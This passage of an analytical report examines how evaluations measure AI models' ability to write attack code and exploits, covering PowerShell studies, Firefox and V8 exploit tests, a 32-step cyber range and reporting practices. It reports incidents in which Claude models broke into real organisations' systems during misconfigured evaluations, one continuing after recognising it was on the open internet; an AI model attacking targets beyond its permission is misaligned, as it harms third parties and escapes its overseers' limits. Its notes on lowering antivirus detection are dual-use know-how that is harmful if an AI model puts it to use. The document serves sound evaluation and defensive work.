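The PowerShell studies estimate only the last factor. If it is 90% and the other two are 20% and 50%, the attack succeeds 9% of the time. A model that raised the last factor to 99% would increase the total only to 9.9%. A model that instead doubled the chance of getting in would increase the total to 18%, with no change in its test score.

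The results of Pianese and colleagues give a hint about the middle factor. Every reference they scored triggered at least one detection rule of high or critical severity, and a generated script with a perfect score triggers the same rules. A company that used these rules and acted on the alerts would therefore have had a warning in every such case, provided nobody had disguised the script.

Other researchers have measured detection separately. Chen and colleagues cite LLMalMorph, a system whose rewrites of existing Windows malware lowered antivirus detection rates by 10% to 15%.

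Criminals do have a use for code that runs after a break-in. Pianese and colleagues cite LAMEHUG, malware that investigators attribute to the hacking group APT28. While it runs, it queries a Qwen2.5-Coder model for commands that gather information about the infected Windows machine. Pianese and colleagues tested a model from the same family.

### Two Firefox exploits

The best-documented case of exploits that worked only with defences removed comes from Anthropic's work with Mozilla on Firefox in early 2026. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaws the model had found in the browser. To pass, an exploit had to read and write files on the target machine, which a web page should never be able to do. Several hundred runs cost about $4,000 in total and produced two working exploits.

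Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* that the exploits ran in a stripped-down JavaScript shell, a program that runs Firefox's JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser. The shell resembled the part of Firefox that handles web pages, but it lacked the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits what a web page can reach on the computer even after an attacker has taken control of the process that displays it.

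Anthropic calls the exploits crude and says Firefox's layered defences would have stopped them. An attacker would have needed at least one more flaw to escape the sandbox and a way to make the two exploits work together. Sandbox flaws do turn up, so Anthropic treats the result as one necessary part of a full attack.

Ben Asher and colleagues also gave Opus 4.6 a good deal of help, including about 350 chances, hints that pointed it to different pieces of code, and a program that reported whether an exploit worked. Five other Claude models failed the same test. Anthropic warned that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was unlikely to last, although someone who looked only at these results in March 2026 could have concluded that automatic browser exploits were still some way off.

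Anthropic turned the Firefox exercise into a fixed test for its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, a document that describes the model and its tests. The model receives 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 147 and makes five attempts from each, for a total of 250. It earns half a point for a controlled crash and a full point for running the attacker's own code. The test still leaves out the process sandbox and the other layers of defence.

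| Model | Any progress | Full exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.2% | 52.4% |

The last two rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, as the security company NeuralTrust reports it. Anthropic says in the system card for its September models that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on this test too.

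An attacker would need an average of 125 attempts per exploit at Opus 4.6's rate and fewer than two at Mythos Preview's. The same defences were missing for both models, so their absence cannot explain the difference.

Anthropic found that almost every successful run behind the 72.4% figure used the same two bugs, even when the model had started from a different group of crashes. The 250 attempts therefore mostly measure how reliably a model can recognise and exploit those two bugs. When Anthropic removed them and reran the test, Mythos Preview still did best. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

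Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher after the two best bugs were removed. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that the model had recognised these bugs as promising and spent its effort on them but could not finish. A score on a test like this depends on which flaws the evaluator includes, and an easier set of flaws does not raise every model's score.

Tests that only check for a crash would have missed most of the change. On CyberGym, where an input has to crash the vulnerable version of a program, Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 and Mythos Preview scored 0.83. On the Firefox test, they were more than 70 points apart. The table shows a smaller gap of the same kind, with Opus 5 making some progress slightly more often than Mythos Preview but finishing the exploit much less often.

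ExploitBench covers 41 past flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and includes a different kind of protection, V8's internal sandbox, which confines the damage from a memory error. Anthropic reports that every tested model could trigger the flaws, but only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress inside the sandbox, and getting out of it was the next large hurdle. The sandbox stopped nearly all models for a time. However, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, Mythos Preview, with occasional human hints, reached the top level, which means running any code the attacker chooses, on 21 of the 41 flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached it on two.

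### A company network in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on a *cyber range*, a simulated network in which an attacker has to get from one machine to the next. Its simulated attack on a company takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a later saved version of the model completed all 32 in 6 of 10 attempts.

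With only ten attempts per version, the 95% interval runs from 7% to 65% for the first result and from 26% to 88% for the second. If both versions had the same true success rate of around 50%, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide in about a quarter of such comparisons. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that a model can complete the whole sequence than that the newer version is better at it.

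Even a 30% completion rate requires high reliability at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, it would take a success rate of 96.3% per step, and a 60% completion rate would take 98.4%. A small improvement in the success rate per step can therefore double the number of completed attacks.

The institute cautions that its range has no active defenders and that the model is not penalized for actions that would set off alerts. If each step had a small, independent chance of raising an alarm that ended the attack, attacks with more steps would be less likely to succeed.

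| Chance of being stopped at each step | Completed attacks, if 60% succeed without defenders |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 2% | 31% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 2% |

These percentages are only an illustration, since a real attack involves many more than 32 commands and some are far more likely to be detected than others. But they show why a result from an undefended range is weak evidence of how an attack would fare on a monitored network, though somewhat stronger evidence for an unmonitored one.

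Unnamed outside testers reached a similar judgement about an early version of Mythos Preview. Their ranges contained common real-world faults, such as outdated software and reused passwords. The model completed a simulated company-network attack that the testers estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. In the same system card, Anthropic concludes from this that the model can attack at least small company networks from start to finish without help, if those networks have no active defences, little monitoring and a slow response.

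The model did not complete a range that simulated industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, fully updated sandbox.

### Versions, noise and the choice of target

A real target also differs from a test machine in ways unrelated to security products, most obviously in its software version. Mozilla fixed the flaws behind the Firefox test in version 148, so the exploits threaten only people who have not installed it. An exploit test cannot measure how many people that is, because the number depends on update habits. Bessa and colleagues note that Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 in 2025 and expect the number of unpatched machines to grow, which would keep old exploits useful for longer.

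The age of the training data also matters for generated commands. RedShell's output contains outdated web addresses and arguments that would still work on an old test machine with a copy of the old files, but would stop the attack on a current one.

Repeated runs can make code look more reliable than it is. Liguori et al. and Pianese et al. restored the same snapshot before every run, so repeated successes show only that the code works on that one machine. The command `Get-LocalGroupMember Administrators`, which lists a computer's administrators, works every time on an English Windows system and fails every time on a German one, where the group is called "Administratoren". To find out whether code works on other machines, an evaluator would have to vary the language, the software versions and the user's permissions between runs.

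Some outcomes that earn credit in a test would harm a real attacker. The Firefox test gives half a point for a controlled crash because it shows partial control over the program. But a real user would notice the crash, and Firefox may send Mozilla a report that helps its developers find the flaw. An attacker who crashes the browser before the exploit succeeds may lose both the victim and the exploit. Few success checks deduct points for such outcomes.

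Finally, evaluators choose the target, so the model does not have to find an organisation worth attacking, work out which software it runs or persuade someone there to open a web page. This makes the test easier than a real attack on one particular organisation. But a fixed target makes the test harder than a real attack by a criminal who will take any victim, because that criminal can try many organisations. If an attack succeeds against 9% of organisations, as in the calculation above, an attacker who tries 20 of them has an 85% chance of getting into at least one. That figure assumes the outcomes are independent. If all 20 use the same antivirus program and it recognises the code, all 20 attacks fail.

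### Why a test can understate ability

Ben Asher and colleagues say their Firefox test measured the "capability floor" of Opus 4.6, not the most a determined attacker could get out of it. The same caution applies to most published scores, for several reasons.

One difference is the number of attempts. Pianese and colleagues took a single output for each description, whereas an attacker can ask for many and keep the one that works. The CyberGym scores for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 also come from one attempt per task.

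Budgets matter even more for agents, because they can use extra time to correct their mistakes. The outside testers of Mythos Preview found that its performance was still rising when it reached their token limit, so Anthropic treats their results as a lower bound. The model's failure on the industrial range shows only that it couldn't succeed within that limit. A short budget can also make a weaker model look about as dangerous as a stronger one. The blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 5* that on ExploitBench and a similar test, ExploitGym, Opus 5 kept close to the stronger Mythos 5 when both had two hours but fell behind when they had six.

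Missing tools have a similar effect. Anthropic says that Claude works best when it can run a program to check whether it has reached its goal. The models in the PowerShell studies had no such program and could not run their code before submitting it. An attacker with a Windows machine can easily provide such a program.

The Decoder reports that occasional human hints also raised scores on ExploitBench, from an average of 4.30 to 5.51 out of 16 for GPT-5.5 and from 9.55 to 9.90 for Mythos Preview. Part of GPT-5.5's gain may have another cause, because its unaided runs used OpenAI's Codex software. If the hints caused the gain, tests without human help understate the abilities of weaker models more than those of stronger ones, which would matter because weaker models are easier to obtain.

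Refusals lower a model's score even when it has the skill to write the attack. Chen and colleagues saw high refusal rates for o3 and GPT-5, but they used single prompts and warn against applying those rates to agents. They cite BountyBench, a test of attacks on real software, in which OpenAI's Codex tool refused 11.2% of the time and the other agents never did. A model's refusal rate thus depends on the software around it as well as on its training.

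Developers sometimes test a model without the restrictions that its customers face, and the resulting scores overstate what the public can do with it. Opus 5 made full Firefox exploits in more than half of its attempts, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic blocks exploit generation and penetration testing in the released version. A stranger's chance of getting an exploit from the public service should therefore be much lower than the test score, though Anthropic lets approved security professionals apply for an exemption.

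Grading errors can also hide successes. Anthropic revised its earlier scores on Cybench, the set of capture-the-flag challenges, after discovering that it had marked some correct answers as wrong.

### Evaluations that reached real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model) had broken into the systems of real organisations during security evaluations. The evaluators had misconfigured the tests and left the models with internet access, and the models treated everything they could reach as part of the exercise. According to Anthropic, Claude was still working on its assigned task in each case and did not try to escape from the test environment.

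These are successes at level 5, against targets that nobody had prepared. Anthropic says the models neither found nor exploited any complex vulnerabilities, so the successes did not require exceptional skill. A test environment can be harder than a real target because evaluators who want to tell strong models apart choose difficult flaws in well-maintained software such as Firefox, while many organisations leave much simpler weaknesses open.

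A fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. In tests with the sandbox removed, Opus 4.6 exploited Firefox in only two of several hundred tries, and Anthropic later described its success rate at developing exploits on its own as close to zero. That description fairly summarized the tests, but it would have been a poor guide to whether the model could break into someone's network.

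The incidents do not yield a success rate. Anthropic found the first three by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Dividing three by 141,000 would not give a success rate, because most of those runs may never have touched an outside system. Calculating one would require a count of the real systems that the models attacked without success. The search also missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident, and Anthropic then widened it to about 481 million transcripts.

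The older model sometimes continued after seeing evidence that it was on the open internet, while the latest one stopped when it recognised this. A test in which every target is permitted measures only whether a model can carry out an attack. Measuring whether it would attack a real organisation without permission requires a separate test, with targets that the model has good reason to believe are real.

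## When the three measures disagree about the same models

Evaluators often score the same models in several ways, and the scores can give different rankings or different gaps between models. This happened in three of the PowerShell comparisons.

### ChatGPT 3.5 against models trained for the task

In the 2024 study, Liguori and colleagues gave ChatGPT 3.5 a description of the task with one example, followed by a list of intents. They had fine-tuned their own models on about 900 pairs from the same collection as the test. The table shows the results in percent. For the fine-tuned models, the similarity scores are for the versions that the team also parse-checked.

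| Measure | ChatGPT 3.5 | CodeT5+ | CodeGPT | CodeGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit-distance similarity | 33.84 | 50.23 | 50.17 | 48.67 |
| METEOR | 22.14 | 47.87 | 45.34 | 44.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 20.61 | 38.86 | 38.63 | 35.45 |
| Free of parse errors | 95.58 | 91.15 | 98.23 | 98.23 |
| F1 for system events | 82.92 | 88.35 | 88.42 | 88.24 |

ChatGPT is about 16 points behind on edit distance but only about 5 behind on system events. Its commands may look different from the references and still do nearly the same thing, but these gaps don't establish that because they are on different scales. Even an empty script gets credit for PowerShell's start-up events. If those made up half of each reference's events, an empty script would score 67%. The 5-point gap would then cover 16% of the remaining 33 points, making it about as large as the edit-distance gap.

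The unknown baseline matters less if we compare how far each model falls short of a perfect score. On edit distance, ChatGPT falls short by 66 points and the fine-tuned models by about 50, so ChatGPT's shortfall is roughly a third larger. On system events, the shortfalls are 17 and 12 points, so ChatGPT's is about 40% larger. By this calculation, ChatGPT is proportionally further behind the fine-tuned models in behaviour than in text.

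The 5-point behavioural gap may also be due to chance. If ChatGPT's score also comes from a sample of only 35 commands, different results on two of them could account for the whole gap.

The parse check ranks the models differently. ChatGPT made five parse errors and the fine-tuned CodeT5+ made ten, although Liguori and colleagues say in their summary that the fine-tuned models outperform ChatGPT on all metrics. This difference is also small. If both models were equally likely to make parse errors, 15 errors would split at least this unevenly about 30% of the time.

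ChatGPT is still last on every similarity score and on system events. This may be because its commands work less often, or because the fine-tuned models learned the methods that the dataset's creators prefer, which would raise both kinds of score. A check of whether the commands succeeded could separate these explanations, but the study did not include one.

### Compressed models that parse worse or behave worse

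*Quantisation* stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Pianese and colleagues compared models at 16 bits per weight with versions at 4 bits. For a model with seven billion parameters, going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the weights from about 14 gigabytes to about 3.5.

The table shows how many scripts parsed and how many triggered exactly the same detection rules as the reference. The p-values come from a test that compares each script's rule overlap before and after compression, and they are corrected for testing several models. A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce such a consistent shift.

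| Model | Parses: 16-bit → 4-bit | Same rules: 16-bit → 4-bit | p-value for rule overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 93.4%, reported as unaffected | 48.4% → 35.9% | below 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 86.8%, reported as unaffected | 46.6% → 39.2% | 0.041 |
| Yi-Coder | 84.7% → 68.6% | 41.3% → 40.2% | 0.855 |
| Unnamed model | 78.8% → 79.2% | 30.8% → 32.0% | 0.305 |

Compression appears to have harmed only Yi-Coder when judged by the parse check, but DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder when judged by the detection rules. Similarity scores fell most for DeepSeek-Coder and least for Qwen2.5-Coder. After compression, Yi-Coder has the lowest parse rate of the four models and the highest rate of matching behaviour, although it leads Qwen2.5-Coder by only about two scripts.

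Yi-Coder's result is the hardest to understand. After compression, about 38 more of its 236 scripts failed to parse, mostly because a command lacked an argument. PowerShell doesn't run a script it cannot parse, yet the number of matching scripts fell by only two or three. Pianese and colleagues describe Yi-Coder as resilient in behaviour and sensitive in syntax, but they don't explain how both can be true. The following explanations are untested inferences.

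- The scripts that stopped parsing may have been wrong already. At full precision, about 124 of the 212 scripts in the behaviour comparison did not match their references, so there was plenty of room for new parse errors that cost no matches. Long scripts are more likely than short ones both to contain a parse error and to miss a rule.
- Some of the new parse errors may be in the 24 samples that the behaviour comparison leaves out.
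- The behaviour comparison may also leave out scripts that did not run. If it counted only scripts that parse, the share of all scripts that match would have fallen from about 35% to 28%, a drop of 7 points instead of 1.
- Some rules match the text of a command line, so a command could trigger them even if PowerShell rejected it.

DeepSeek-Coder's result is easier to explain, though the explanation is also an inference. Brackets and pipes are common in PowerShell code, but a particular registry path or option may appear only a few times in the training data. Compression could therefore make the model less accurate on such details without harming its syntax. A script with the wrong path still parses, but it no longer matches a rule that depends on that path. DeepSeek-Coder's drop in similarity fits this explanation.

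Lower precision may not be the only cause of any of these changes. Pianese and colleagues trained the compressed models with QLoRA, which keeps the compressed weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The models being compared therefore differ in both their training and their precision. To isolate the effect of precision, they could have compressed the models they had already trained at full precision and tested them again.

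### RedShell: ahead on similarity, level on function

RedShell's version of Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 0.56 on edit-distance similarity, compared with 0.34 for ChatGPT 3.5, but ChatGPT did slightly better in the functional test with ten prompts. Bessa's thesis on RedShell gives the test counts.

| Result on ten prompts | RedShell | ChatGPT 3.5 | Qwen2.5-Coder before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the expected effect | 7 | 8 | 6 |
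| Followed accepted practice | 10 | 7 | 8 |

Fine-tuning raised the median similarity from about 0.2 to more than 0.5, but only one more command worked.

The similarity comparison and the functional test used different versions of RedShell and different output from ChatGPT. For similarity, Bessa and colleagues copied ChatGPT 3.5's scores from the 2024 study instead of running the model. The paper doesn't say which version of ChatGPT the functional test used, but according to the thesis it was also 3.5. RedShell was trained on the original 1,127 commands for the similarity comparison and on the enlarged dataset for the functional test. The enlarged dataset barely changed the edit-distance score, so the difference in training data probably doesn't explain the reversal.

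ChatGPT's lead of eight to seven is no evidence that it is better. Both models failed the first prompt, only RedShell succeeded on the second, and only ChatGPT succeeded on the third and fourth. Their results therefore differed on three prompts, which cannot split more evenly than two to one. The 95% intervals for the success rates are 35% to 93% for RedShell and 44% to 97% for ChatGPT. The test doesn't show that the models are equally good either, because a sample this small could hide a large difference.

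In the thesis, Bessa also measured how similar each failed command was to its corrected version. RedShell's three failures scored 0.79, 0.58 and 0.77, and ChatGPT's two scored 0.49 and 0.42. Bessa concludes that RedShell's mistakes are easier to correct. But on the first prompt, both models got the web address wrong, and their commands scored 0.79 and 0.49. A tester needs about as long to find the right address in either case.

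The counts also depend on testing each stage separately. The second stage uses a script that the first should have downloaded. All three models failed the first stage, yet RedShell got credit for the second, so the evaluators must have supplied the missing script. If each model had been required to use its own earlier results, all three attacks would have stopped at the first stage. The same test can therefore be summarised as 60% to 80% of commands working or as no attack completed.

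### What to report

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* sets two conditions for a rigorous evaluation. *Task validity* means that a model succeeds at the task if and only if it has the ability the evaluator wants to measure. *Outcome validity* means that the evaluation records a success if and only if the model completed the task. The paper's checklist covers both and adds a third part on reporting.

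Using a parse rate as evidence that attacks work violates outcome validity, because code can parse and still do nothing. A test run with the defences off can satisfy task validity if the claim is about code that runs after a break-in, but not if it is about attacks on a monitored network.

The table lists what an evaluation of attack code should report and, for each item, a problem from the published studies that it addresses. The last column shows where in the checklist each item fits best.

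| What to report | Problem it addresses | Part of the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Counts at all five levels, out of the same total | Pianese and colleagues parsed 236 scripts but compared the behaviour of 212 | Reporting |
| Scores for an empty script and for the reference itself | The 2024 event scores have no baseline, and three references do not parse | Outcome validity |
| Intervals, and the number of intents on which two models differ | RedShell and ChatGPT differed on three prompts | Reporting |
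| Variation between repeated runs | Bessa and colleagues compared three-run averages with scores copied from another study | Reporting |
| A hand-checked sample of passes and fails | 44% of the Java exploits that passed a message check never ran the vulnerable code | Outcome validity |
| Defences and starting position | The first Firefox exploits worked only without the browser's sandbox | Task validity |
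| Exact model version and training method | The compressed models had also been trained differently | Reporting |

Evaluators should run the reference code twice from the same snapshot. If the two runs differ, no generated script can be expected to match the reference perfectly. Evaluators should also apply the success check to the reference, because a task that the expert's code fails may be impossible on that machine.

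Running one script several times shows only how much the results vary because of the machine. Measuring how much the model's output varies requires asking it for several scripts. An evaluator who reports only variation from the machine may make an unreliable model look consistent.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) tests whether AI agents can improve on published machine-learning results, and its design shows how to apply the checklist. Each task starts from a reproduction of the published result that a person has verified, which serves the same purpose as running the reference first. A separate agent scores the work with a standard program, so the tested agent cannot supply its own grader. Another agent looks for attempts to game the evaluation, and the researchers compared its judgements with human judgements. They also report variation between runs and name the lack of a human baseline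 as the main gap.

### One hundred scripts, summarised as 95% or 20%

In this invented example, an evaluator asks a model for 100 scripts and gets the results below. Level 5 would require a real target, so the evaluator uses the closest safe substitute, a test machine with its normal defences switched on.

| Level | Generated scripts | Empty script | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Parses | 95 | 100 | 97 |
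| 2. Runs without error | 74 | 100 | 90 |
| 3. Triggers the same rules as the reference | 48 | 10 | 94 (second run) |
| 4. Has the intended effect, defences off | 40 | 4 | 88 |
| 5. Has the intended effect, defences on (substitute for a real target) | 20 | 0 | 35 |

Of the scripts, 95% are valid PowerShell (95% interval 89% to 98%), but 20% work on a defended machine (95% interval 13% to 29%). A reader who sees only the first figure in a headline might think the model almost always succeeds.

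The empty script parses every time and never reports an error, which makes the first headline result much less impressive. At level 3, it matches the ten references that trigger no rules. At level 4, it passes four success checks because the intents ask for a protection to be switched off and the evaluator had already done so. Those checks can't show whether the model's code works unless the protections are on before it runs.

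Only 35 of the expert's reference scripts work with the defences on, so most of the model's 80 failures there may be due more to the defences than to its coding. On the undefended machine, the model is further behind the expert, with 40 successes to 88.

The evaluator could also raise a percentage by changing the total. If all 40 scripts that work at level 4 are among the 74 that run without error, the evaluator could report that 54% of the runnable scripts work. This figure may help a developer find where scripts fail, but a model could score higher if more of its faulty scripts crashed instead of running and doing the wrong thing. Using all 100 scripts as the total at every level prevents this.

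Finally, the evaluator checks half of the level 4 results by hand. Of 20 passes, 4 turn out to be false, and of 30 fails, 3 turn out to be scripts that work. The estimated number of working scripts is

40 × 16/20 + 60 × 3/30 = 32 + 6 = 38.

This estimate is close to the original 40 only because the false passes and false fails nearly cancel out. It has a margin of about seven in either direction because the hand check covers only half the scripts. Checking only the passes would have given an estimate of 32 and missed the six working scripts that the success check probably rejected.
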